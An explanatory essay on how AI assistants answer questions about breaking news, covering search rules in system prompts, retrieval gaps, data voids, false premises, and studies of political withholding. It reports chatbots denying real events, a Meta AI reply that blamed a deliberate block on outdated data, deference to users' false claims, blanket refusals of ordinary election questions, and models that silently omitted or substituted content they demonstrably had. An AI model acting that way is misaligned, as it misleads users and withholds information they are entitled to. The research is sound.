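One remedy is to make the decision to search independent of the model's confidence. Anthropic reportedly did this for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. *Claude Opus 4.7*, a comparison of system prompts by GitHub user elvec1o, shows a new section called "search_first" at the top of the rules on Claude's behaviour in the 17 April prompt. A fuller text in Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* tells Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, and adds that "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search". Its examples include who holds a role, what something costs and whether a law still applies. It also tells Claude not to end a reply by offering to look up something the user has already asked for.

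The rule deals with the paradox fairly directly, because Claude could search without first doubting that Maduro was president. It would only have to recognise a factual question about the present. That is much easier, but Claude could still get it wrong, since a question that sounds absurd can look like a hypothetical or a joke.

It is unclear whether the rule is still in force. In the Diffchecker comparison, it appears on only one side, apparently that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have dropped it for the newer Fable 5 or moved it to another part of the instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes a version of the prompt used in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions used with search turned on. Outsiders therefore have no official text of the instructions that matter most for breaking news. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt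 really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes asking Fable 5.1 about an instruction missing from its published prompt. The model replied that the software adds separate blocks for features such as web search. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one fits Anthropic's description.

The published prompts contain only weaker or narrower versions of the rule. For chats without search, Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) has Claude point users to web search for current news, and neither confirm nor deny events after its knowledge cutoff that it can't verify. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, makes search compulsory for one subject, the dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child. Claude must look up the product's label when it can search, and must not give a number from memory when it can't. A wrong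 dose could do enough harm to justify a search every time.

Searching every time adds expense and delay, and it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of Kale's questions about older facts. It had answered 243 of these correctly without search, and it got 33 of those wrong once it could search. But it also corrected 295 of the 438 it had got wrong, so searching helped far more often than it hurt.

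Search also made the models overconfident. For GPT-5 mini, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy rose from 0.10 without search to 0.27 with it, and the gap also grew for the other three models. An assistant that always searches could therefore deny fewer real events but sound more confident when it has found the wrong information.

A developer can also enforce the search in software, as OpenAI does with its special search model, instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction. Kale tried a simple version, in which a program always searched Google first and gave the model a summary of the top two results. All four models answered more of the current questions correctly this way than when they ran their own searches. Some of the gain probably came from better search results, since even GPT-5, which searched for 92% of the questions on its own, improved by almost 20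 percentage points.

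## What a search misses in the first hours

An assistant that searches every time can still miss a real event, because a report passes through several systems before the model can read it. Suppose a local reporter publishes three paragraphs about the explosion at the harbour. A *crawler*, a program that visits websites and copies their pages, has to find the article and add it to an *index*, the stored collection of pages that a search engine searches. The article must then rank among the first few results, because the model receives only those. If any of these steps fails, the result is a retrieval gap, and nothing in the model's input shows that the article exists.

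### Where reports drop out

In the first minutes, an article about the event may not be in the search index yet. Crawlers tend to visit large news sites more often than small ones, so a national broadcaster's story can become searchable before the local paper's, even if the local paper published first. Nobody seems to have measured how long indexing takes for the search systems behind AI assistants.

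Some publishers also try to keep crawlers out, usually with a robots.txt file that lists the parts of a website automated visitors should leave alone. Crawlers can ignore this file. The BBC uses one against AI companies and has threatened Perplexity with legal action for copying its content. Suzgun and colleagues, who took their test questions from BBC articles, checked how often each chatbot cited the BBC. xAI's Grok 4 cited it 28.5% of the time and GPT-5 0.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini never did. The researchers suspect that Grok's figure comes from looser crawling rather than better search. They cite a report by the security company DataDome in which one request to Grok to fetch a page produced 16 visits from 12 addresses, none of which identified itself as xAI.

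Blocking reduced accuracy less than one might expect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90.4% of the questions correctly without ever citing the BBC, presumably because other outlets carried the same facts. In the first hour of an event, though, only one newsroom may have the story, and if it blocks the crawler, the assistant can't find the story elsewhere.

Even after an article is indexed, pages about something else can outrank it. Karkar and Chopra (2026) give an example from a forecasting test in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*. They asked a model whether "MATS applications", meaning those for an academic programme, would open in March. The model correctly answered yes from memory. When they added news extracts from a search, mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, the model changed its answer to no. A query about the harbour could go wrong in the same way if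 the best-known pages describe the fire there two years ago.

Language affects ranking too. In the BBC test, accuracy was 79.3% for questions in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for questions in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi. The search had often returned English pages on the same subject, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when answering Hindi questions. Comprehension was probably not the problem, since they wrote fluent Hindi.

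Suzgun and colleagues suggest that search engines may index pages in Hindi's Devanagari script poorly, or mishandle the spelling of Hindi names. Part of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi runs more local stories, on which the chatbots did worse in every language. The researchers also sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the rankings, so users in India might get better results.

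Assistants can also help users by finding sources in other languages. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, described cases where the only article refuting a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and the assistant found it and explained it in English. This helps an English speaker more than an ordinary search would, but only if someone has written the Turkish article and the search engine has indexed it.

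### How accurate assistants are on same-day news

With search on, four of the six chatbots in the BBC test correctly answered more than 90% of the 2,100 questions asked over fourteen days. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6%, just ahead of Grok 4 on 95.0%. Gemini 3 Pro got 93.7% right, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. In 2022, the best systems scored roughly 60% on a comparable test with questions from weekly news quizzes.

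Some chatbots depended on search more than others. Without it, accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and 46 for Grok 4. Out of 25 questions a day, Grok 4 went from fewer than one wrong answer to about twelve.

The multiple-choice format raised all the models' scores, but by different amounts. On the one day when the researchers removed the options, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 11 percentage points, Grok 4's by 13 and GPT-4o mini's by 22. The average without options, about 70%, is closer to what a user would experience. It may still be too high, because the test questions stated the date and asked for one precise detail, while people who have just heard a bang tend to ask vaguer questions.

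Three language models sorted all 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories by majority vote and attributed 71.5% of them to retrieval failures. In 38.8% of cases, the search returned nothing useful, and in 32.7%, it returned a relevant page with different details. The chatbot had found the right page and misread it in only 3.3% of cases. In another 8.2%, it had found relevant evidence but relied on its own reasoning instead.

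These shares are approximate, since the three models all disagreed with one another on 9.4% of the errors. The categories also don't distinguish a bad search engine from a bad query by the assistant. Still, a chatbot that found the right page nearly always gave the right answer.

The test has other limits. It had no human readers for comparison. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and then came first, although the researchers estimate that writing them gave it an advantage of about one percentage point at most. They describe the systems as the ones the public uses, but tested them through developer interfaces, where search settings and instructions can differ from those in the apps. The BBC, which is prominent on the web, had already published every answer, typically within the previous 24 hours. The results therefore show how assistants handle the first day of a well-covered story, but not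 how they handle questions twenty minutes after an explosion, when there may be one article or none.

Journalists who graded whole replies were much less impressed, finding at least one significant problem in 45% of them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, describes a test by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 shared questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists evaluated 2,709 replies for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

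Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of the replies, so the 45% figure doesn't measure how many were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and covers replies with no sources or with links that don't support the claim. Each question also told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Ordinary users rarely ask for this, and it gave the assistant an extra way to fail. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its replies, mostly because of sourcing.

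In the EBU and BBC's test of AI assistants, 47% of replies to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of replies to a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had happened in late March, about two months before the test. By then, the many available articles gave different death tolls because journalists had written them on different days. The EBU and BBC list fast-moving stories among the subjects that assistants find hardest.

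There appears to be no newer edition of the EBU's 2025 study. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but it was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). All four assistants have changed a great deal since the study. In the BBC's own results, the share of replies with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% between its first study, published in February 2025, and the EBU study.

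### A faithful answer from the wrong page

One error from the BBC test shows why an assistant often can't warn users that its search missed a source. Researchers asked chatbots in Hindi about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC Hindi article the researchers had used gave 7%, but the search returned English-language maritime pages that gave 10–12%, and the chatbots answered from those.

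Everything after the search went as it should. The page was about the right subject and contained a clear figure, which the answer matched. The figure may have been correct, because the English sources were describing a different scope and period. Suzgun and colleagues call such replies "smart wrong" answers.

The assistant had no sign of trouble that would have prompted it to warn the user, such as two pages that disagreed or results that were plainly off the subject. The 7% figure was only in an article that the search hadn't returned, so the model had nothing to compare with the figure it had. Its confidence didn't indicate a problem either, since a clear statement on a relevant page is normally a good reason to be confident. A second search in Hindi might have found the 7% figure, but the first results gave the assistant no reason to run one.

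The assistant could have named the page and its date. A user who had seen 7% on BBC Hindi could then have worked out that the two figures came from different places. Naming the source and date matters more for an unfolding event, where correct reports go out of date within the hour. If the search returns a national agency's early story about three people injured at the harbour, but misses the local paper's update that two of them have died, the assistant will report three injured and link to a respectable agency's story that matches its reply.

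### Questions that contain a mistake

Users also introduce errors into their queries when they misremember a name or mix up two stories. To test this, Suzgun and colleagues took English questions from four days of their test and changed one detail in each to create a false premise. One asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the American government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave 53%, but the figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. The researchers also added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

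The four chatbots in this part of the test scored between 88% and 96% on accurate questions and between 19% and 70% on those with a false detail.

| Chatbot | Correct answers with a false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The second column probably matters more to a user. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning identified most of the false details, but the model then often chose a wrong option anyway. An ordinary conversation has no options to choose from, and a reply that points out the mistake already gives the user most of what they need. The answer format doesn't explain GPT-5's errors in the same way, because it accepted 64% of the false details and gave answers that fitted them.

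A search can reinforce a user's mistake. If the assistant includes the mistake in its query, the engine looks for pages that match it, and a page with the right number but the wrong organisation looks like confirmation. Suzgun and colleagues compare this to flattery, except that the model defers to the user's factual claims instead of their opinions.

The researchers designed these questions to mislead and asked each chatbot only 100, all in English. Real users' mistakes may be easier to catch. The scores therefore don't measure how often chatbots fail on ordinary questions that contain a mistake.

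In January 2026, ChatGPT wrongly treated the true report of Maduro's capture as a false premise. A month later, GPT-5 accepted most of the false premises in this test. Training a model to doubt users more will reduce the second kind of error, but it may increase the first unless the search returns evidence that shows whether the claim is true.

### Data voids and early rumours

Sometimes very little reliable material exists for a search to return. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and danah boyd of the research institute Data & Society called this a *data void*, meaning a search term with few relevant results, none, or only bad ones. Breaking news is one of the situations they describe. Before an explosion at a harbour, for example, a search for the harbour returns tide tables and a page about its history, because nobody had a reason to write anything else. After the explosion, thousands of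 people search for it at once. Reporters need time to check what happened, while anyone with a theory can publish immediately, so rumours can fill the results first.

A better search engine could close an ordinary retrieval gap but not a data void, because the reliable article doesn't exist yet. A data void can also be harder for an assistant to recognise than an empty page of results, since the search may return ten pages that all agree.

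During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a claim spread that data from the flight tracker Flightradar24 showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Six days after the claim appeared online, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, asked 11 leading chatbots about it. Six repeated it as fact. Perplexity's automated account on the social network X also endorsed it, citing "multiple credible reports". Multiple reports are poor evidence when they all repeat the same rumour, and after six days corrections still did not outweigh them.

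Some groups create such material deliberately. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, a research group cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard believes the network aims to influence chatbots rather than win human readers. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper that found AI tools give inaccurate information more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

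Speculation in reputable newspapers can mislead a model too. Karkar and Chopra asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. From memory, the model answered no, with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines from April and May suggesting that such a rise was likely, it answered yes, with a confidence of 0.65. The tariffs did not exceed 150%. Across the four models and six subjects in the test, accuracy averaged about 64% without news extracts and 62% with ten extracts per question. These were forecasts, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but early reports of an unfolding event contain a lot of similar speculation about what is "likely" or "expected".

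Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has come closest to observing a gap in search results as it is filled. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once just before they published their own article and again afterwards. In August the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months. For example, after a passenger was nearly sucked out of a Ryanair plane, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said a fake photograph of the window was real. Grok also presented a video of a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv.

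Once Full Fact's articles were online, many answers improved. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact when they corrected other mistakes. But two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then stated that he wasn't the mayor. He wasn't yet mayor at Grok 4's training cutoff in November 2024, so the new mistake may have come from its training data.

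The total of 39 can't be turned into an error rate because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, and some entries cover several models. Most concern pictures and videos, which are a harder test than asking whether something happened. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface rather than ChatGPT itself, and supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it tested them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when there were fact checks to find, so the result doesn't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day.

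Chatbots did better in a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. The researchers took 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, and put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. All six rejected the premise of a leading question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

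This looks much better than GPT-5's 36% on altered BBC questions, probably in part because fact checks were available. The oldest of NPR's false stories had been circulating since December 2025, and NewsGuard had written a fact check of every one. By contrast, nobody had written an article explaining that the Heritage Foundation was not the source of the 53% figure. An assistant can repeat a published correction, but without one it has to work out the error for itself. Most falsehoods about an unfolding event have no published correction for at least a few hours.

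The language of the question may also matter. When NPR asked in English how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked a similar question in Mandarin, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed, and Microsoft's Copilot cited a fake news site. The chatbots also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of language.

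### What an empty search means

Assistants now rarely tell users that they have no answer. They refused to answer 17 of the 3,113 questions (0.5%) in the EBU and BBC study, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the chatbots in NewsGuard's audits gained access to live search. The share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero, while the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*.

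If every other reply was accurate, those figures imply that accurate replies also rose, from about 51% to 65%. Search turned a little under half of the old non-answers into accurate answers and the rest into false ones. NewsGuard chose contested subjects where false claims were already circulating, so for most news a larger share would become accurate. Still, when a search misses something today, an assistant seems more likely to make a confident mistake than to say it found nothing.

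When an assistant finds nothing, it can describe the result in three ways that sound alike. "I found nothing about an explosion" describes one search. "Nothing has been reported" is a claim about every publisher, including those the search engine hasn't indexed, those that block it, and those writing in another language. "Nothing happened" is a claim about what happened at the harbour. The search supports only the first statement. GPT-4o made the second kind of claim when it wrote that there was "no public record" of a meeting between Biden and Xi, and Perplexity did the same when it called the capture of Maduro unsupported by credible reporting.

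The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists an "inaccurate claim about source availability" as a separate error. An assistant would presumably make this error if it told a user that no outlet had covered the explosion when one had.

An empty search is still evidence, and how much it is worth depends on how likely the search was to find a report if the event was real. Call that chance *r*, and let *p* be the probability that the event happened, judged before the search. If a search about an event that never happened always comes back empty, then

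P(event happened | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose the user's account puts the probability of an explosion, *p*, at 50%. Twenty minutes after an explosion, a search might have a 10% chance of finding a report, so an empty result lowers the probability only to 47%. A day later, the chance of finding a report might be 95%, and an empty result lowers the probability to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but an empty search is much weaker evidence in the first minutes than a day later, and an assistant that treats both alike will be badly wrong in one of the two cases.

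The assistant can't determine *r* from its search results, but it can estimate it roughly from when and where the event happened and the language people there write in. An American raid on a foreign capital should appear in a search very quickly, but a road crash in Kanpur might still be missing a day later, at least from a search that favours English pages.

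## Why a missing answer is read as suppression

A user who gets an empty reply has to guess what it means, as an assistant does when a search returns nothing. After a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, some of Trump's supporters took the lack of an answer from a chatbot as proof that its owner was hiding the news, and they were partly right.

### Meta AI and the shooting in Butler

On 13 July 2024, a man shot at presidential candidate Donald Trump during a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Chatbots handled the next few hours badly, according to The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024). ChatGPT dismissed rumours of an assassination attempt as misinformation. Perplexity said there were "no reports of Trump or anyone else being shot or injured", but the same reply included accurate details of the incident. Meta AI, the assistant in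 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, provided no recent or credible information.

At some point after the shooting, Meta programmed its assistant not to answer questions about the attempt to kill Trump and to give a generic reply that it couldn't provide any information. Joel Kaplan, Meta's vice president for global policy, explained why on 30 July in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*. He wrote that chatbots are unreliable about events after their training, and that in the first hours after the shooting the public also had to sort through conflicting reports and conspiracy theories, including claims that nobody had tried to kill Trump.

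*How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt*, from the disinformation research group DFRLab, describes an X user who asked Grok about the gunman's supposed appearance in a video by the investment company BlackRock. Grok reportedly replied that the odds of a coincidence were "extremely low". The user concluded that the attack was "an inside job", and the post drew more than 428,000 views.

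But the block lasted much longer than the confusion. Cercone and Swann (2024), reporters at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describe a screenshot that a user posted on 28 July, fifteen days after the shooting. Asked about the assassination attempt, Meta AI had declined to help, saying its information wasn't always current. The user then asked about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign and got a long, detailed answer covering her 21 July announcement. Old training data can't explain why the assistant could describe events of 21 July but not those of 13 July. The refusal came from a rule, but the reply attributed it to outdated information, so the user had good reason to be suspicious.

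Other replies denied the event. One user asked why Meta AI had so much information about Harris's campaign and none about the attempt on Trump's life. The assistant answered that the attempt was "a fictional event", while the campaign was real. Kaplan called such denials hallucinations and said they had continued in a small number of cases. He didn't explain why the block hadn't stopped them. Perhaps this question didn't match whatever triggered the generic reply, because it asked about the difference between two answers.

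The assistant's silence was Meta's decision, while its denials were a model error. Users could see only that it kept failing to acknowledge the event, so both looked like a single policy.

Another screenshot shows Meta AI replying that it "tried to search for the latest information on Donald Trump" and "didn't find anything about an assassination attempt on him today". Three accounts on X posted it, one with the words "Shamelessly censoring", and together their posts drew more than 175,000 views. Meta AI may have searched in the first hours and found nothing, it may have given a version of the programmed reply, or it may have invented the search. The cause is unclear because Kaplan doesn't say when the block began, and DFRLab calls the exchange only a "supposed" conversation.

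### Several faults and one accusation

Google was also criticized at the time because its search box, which suggests ways to complete a query, offered no suggestions about the assassination attempt. Google said this was because autocomplete's protections against predictions about political violence were out of date. A separate bug made the box complete "president donald" with "duck" or "regan". The bug also affected searches for other politicians. For example, "President Ba" produced "President Barbie" rather than Barack Obama.

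Elon Musk, who owns X and had endorsed Trump, posted that Google had "a search ban on President Donald Trump". Donald Trump Jr. accused the tech companies of interfering in the election to help Harris, and his father told supporters to "go after Meta and Google". Meta had also put a fact-check label on a genuine photograph of Trump with his fist raised. It had meant to label a doctored copy in which the Secret Service agents were smiling, but its software wrongly matched the real photograph to it.

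Within about two weeks, people had seen a deliberate block, a model error, an outdated filter, an autocomplete bug and a wrong label, all involving Trump. At least two of these, the block and the filter, came from the same general caution about violent political news, so the five faults were not independent evidence of a plot. They still understandably looked coordinated, and Kaplan conceded that Meta's two problems could leave people with an impression of bias.

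The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship* (2024) announced an investigation of both companies on 14 August. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Comer Seeks Google, Meta Info Tied to Trump Rally Shooting* (2024), the committee's Republican chairman, James Comer, named technical error, a safety policy and an intent to mislead as possible causes. But in a September letter to the White House, Representative Nancy Mace (2024) described the inquiry as being about why both companies "chose to limit visibility" of information about the assassination attempt. That is a fair description of Meta's block, but not of Google's case, which was caused by an outdated filter and a bug.

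Gizmodo's *Trump Supporters Say Big Tech Is Censoring News* made the opposite mistake by arguing that nobody was censoring anything and that AI was simply "a terrible product that doesn't work well". This fits the denials, but Meta has said it programmed its AI not to answer.

Meta was accused of suppression, meaning that it withheld information its assistant had or could get, and it admitted this. It was also accused of doing so to help Harris, but there is no good evidence for that, and the experts whom Cercone and Swann interviewed didn't believe it. When three PolitiFact staff members repeated the questions on 29 and 30 July, they all got a summary of the assassination attempt, and one of them also got a false statement that Harris had not announced a campaign. Kaplan said that Meta had updated the replies and "should have done this sooner".

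### The hour after Biden withdrew

The chatbots did about as badly with major news about a Democrat. President Joe Biden withdrew from the election on 21 July, eight days after the shooting. For the next hour, almost all the chatbots that The Washington Post tested either denied that he had withdrawn or declined to answer.

Similar failures again had different causes. ChatGPT replied that Biden was still running, but gave the right answer an hour later. Perplexity still listed him as a candidate. Gemini's standard reply to political questions was "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now", with a link to Google Search. Google had announced limits on election questions late the previous year.

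Microsoft's Copilot declined to say who was running for president, but it clearly had the news, because it almost immediately gave the right answer when asked directly whether Biden had dropped out. Microsoft said it was sending election questions to its search engine "out of an abundance of caution", and that rule seems not to have covered the question about Biden.

Earlier that week, the Post had asked Meta AI who Trump's running mate was. The assistant correctly named J.D. Vance, then replaced its answer with "Thanks for asking" and a link to voting information. A user who saw this could be sure that the assistant had the information and that something had removed it.

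Blocking questions about elections in general would have been a strange way for the companies to protect the Democrats. But someone who had seen only Meta AI's replies about Trump and Harris couldn't tell that the restrictions went beyond those two candidates. Users could at least see from Gemini's message which subject was blocked, whereas they had to infer it from Meta AI's generic reply.

### How silence becomes evidence

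The reasoning behind this suspicion can be written out with invented numbers. Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that an assistant is suppressing an event. A suppressing assistant would stay silent 90% of the time, because blocks leak, as Meta's did. The other 95% of the probability belongs to an honest assistant, which stays silent only when it has no information. Call the chance of that *h*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of suppression after a silent reply is

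P(suppression | silence) = (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ [(0.05 × 0.90) + (0.95 × *h*)]

If the user thinks the assistant works from old training data, silence about this morning is what an honest one would nearly always produce, and *h* might be 95%:

0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.9025) = 4.7%

The user ends up about where they started. If the user thinks the assistant searches the live web, an honest one should rarely be silent, and *h* might be 5%:

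0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.0475) = 48.6%

Imagine 2,000 assistants, of which 100 suppress the event and 1,900 are honest. Of the 100 that suppress it, 90 are silent. In the first case, 1,805 honest assistants are silent too, so only about 5% of the silent assistants are suppressing the event. In the second case, only 95 honest assistants are silent, so almost half of the silent assistants are suppressing it.

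Advertising live search makes an unexplained gap more suspicious because it changes what users think the assistant can do, even when the reply is the same. The Washington Post noted in 2024 that many of the top chatbots promoted their access to recent information. Meta's blog posts announcing Meta AI mentioned only uses unrelated to news, but when asked what it was good for, the assistant listed news updates among its uses.

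The user's estimate of *h* can also be wrong. A few hours after the harbour explosion, a working search might still find nothing half the time. With *h* at 50%, the probability of suppression is only about 9%, and a user who assumed *h* was 5% would overestimate it more than fivefold. As reports accumulate, a working search is less likely to find nothing, so suspicion becomes more reasonable. Meta AI's non-answer deserved much more suspicion on 28 July than on the night of the shooting.

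People also differ in how likely they think suppression is to begin with. Someone who distrusts technology companies, or who tends to read official silence as a cover-up, might start at 30% instead of 5%. If that person expects live search to work, one silent reply raises their estimate to 89%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same screenshot and still disagree badly.

An explanation for a missing answer lowers suspicion only if an assistant suppressing the answer would be less likely to offer that explanation than one that doesn't have the answer. "I don't always have access to the most up-to-date information" does not lower suspicion, because Meta's assistant said this while the block was in force.

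### How much political content models withhold

The 5% starting point is invented, and for some models and subjects it is much too low. Several studies have measured how often models withhold political content, using different definitions of withholding.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *hard censorship*, in which a model refuses or gives a placeholder reply, from *soft censorship*, in which it answers but leaves out something important. The researchers asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Of the 156,486 replies, 3.3% were refusals.

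To detect soft censorship, the researchers looked for accusations or praise that at least 80% of the models mentioned and one left out. GPT-4o, for example, omitted a widely mentioned crime for 9% of the 310 relevant figures born in "other developed countries". This measure has weaknesses, since shorter answers leave out more and most of the models were Western. It would also be nearly useless while an event is unfolding, because there is no settled account for the models to repeat.

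Refusals are concentrated in particular subjects. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages, and events that the Chinese government had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The ChatGLM version was the only Chinese one from before August 2023, when rules requiring AI services to restrict political content took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also came from a university background, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown the cause.

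A refusal can also come from a safety rule that has little to do with politics. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such refusals from political censorship. They wrote 3,600 blunt prompts, half based on censored tweets and half on subjects that are sensitive in China, which they also transferred to other countries. They then reduced each prompt to its subject and asked the model only whether it could answer questions about that subject. They defined a refusal of even this harmless question as censorship.

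| Model | Refused the blunt prompt | Refused the harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 25.8% | 11.8% |

Most refusals disappeared when the provocative wording was removed, which suggests the models were reacting more to the wording than to the subject. A model can also refuse a vague question because it handles such questions poorly, so the remaining refusals are harder to interpret than the definition implies. Llama 3.1 8B gave irrelevant or nonsensical output for 87% of the harmless prompts, and its 26.7% figure is based only on the few usable replies.

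The clearest evidence of withholding comes from cases where a model demonstrably has the information. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 writes out before answering with the answers themselves. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. For 12 topics (1.9%), it returned an error or nothing. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning contained keywords from the topic but the answer contained none of them. Neither result occurred for 20 comparison topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal. Answers that left out the keywords were more common for specific events than for general issues, which is a concern for anyone asking such a model about news.

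*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) ruled out ignorance more simply, by putting the information in the prompt. Its system gives models the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and asks them to repeat it. Overall, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the time, DeepSeek about 2.6% and GPT-4.1 3.9%. On topics sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused about 31% of the time and GPT-5 0.4%. DeepSeek also sometimes substituted other text without mentioning it. Asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it produced one calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China".

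These studies mostly concern established history, well-known people and older models, so they don't show how often a current assistant withholds news from the same day. They do suggest that the starting probability of suppression should depend on the assistant and the topic. It should be much higher when someone asks DeepSeek about a protest in Shanghai than when someone asks GPT-5 about a fire at a Norwegian harbour.

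### Signs that separate ignorance from suppression

An outsider can look for several signs, but each one can mislead.

If an assistant has nothing about the harbour explosion, one check is to ask it about an unrelated subject, such as last night's football. If it doesn't have the result either, it is probably cut off from recent news. If it does, old training data can't be the whole explanation for the gap, just as it couldn't be for Meta AI, which knew about Harris's campaign.

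In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful version of this comparison. They wrote requests for help with lawful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often each group of four models refused these requests in English.

| Developer's country | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
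|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for such different answers to otherwise identical requests.

It's easy to read too much into an uneven gap, however. The American models also refused far more often when the request concerned China, although they don't operate under Chinese rules. Perhaps they had learned that organising a petition there can be dangerous. Counting refusals can also miss answers that avoid the task without openly refusing, which made up 23% of the Chinese models' answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

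Pan and Xu made a similar check with 30 less sensitive questions about China, and the Chinese models refused far fewer of them. If poor technology or thin training data had caused all the refusals, the rates should have stayed about the same. But the comparison only works if the topics are equally well covered. An assistant can report last night's football match but not an explosion because hundreds of outlets covered the match and only one local paper covered the explosion. The test can also miss real suppression, because a broad ban on violent events or elections blocks many subjects at once and can look like general ignorance.

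In The Independent, Lubin describes searching Google for "is trump in cognitive decline" and getting a message that no AI summary was available. The same search about Biden produced a summary. This is good evidence that the two names were treated differently, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a political decision, a legal worry about a sitting president or an automatic filter. When asked about the difference, Google said only that its AI features "won't show a response to every query", according to Blavity.

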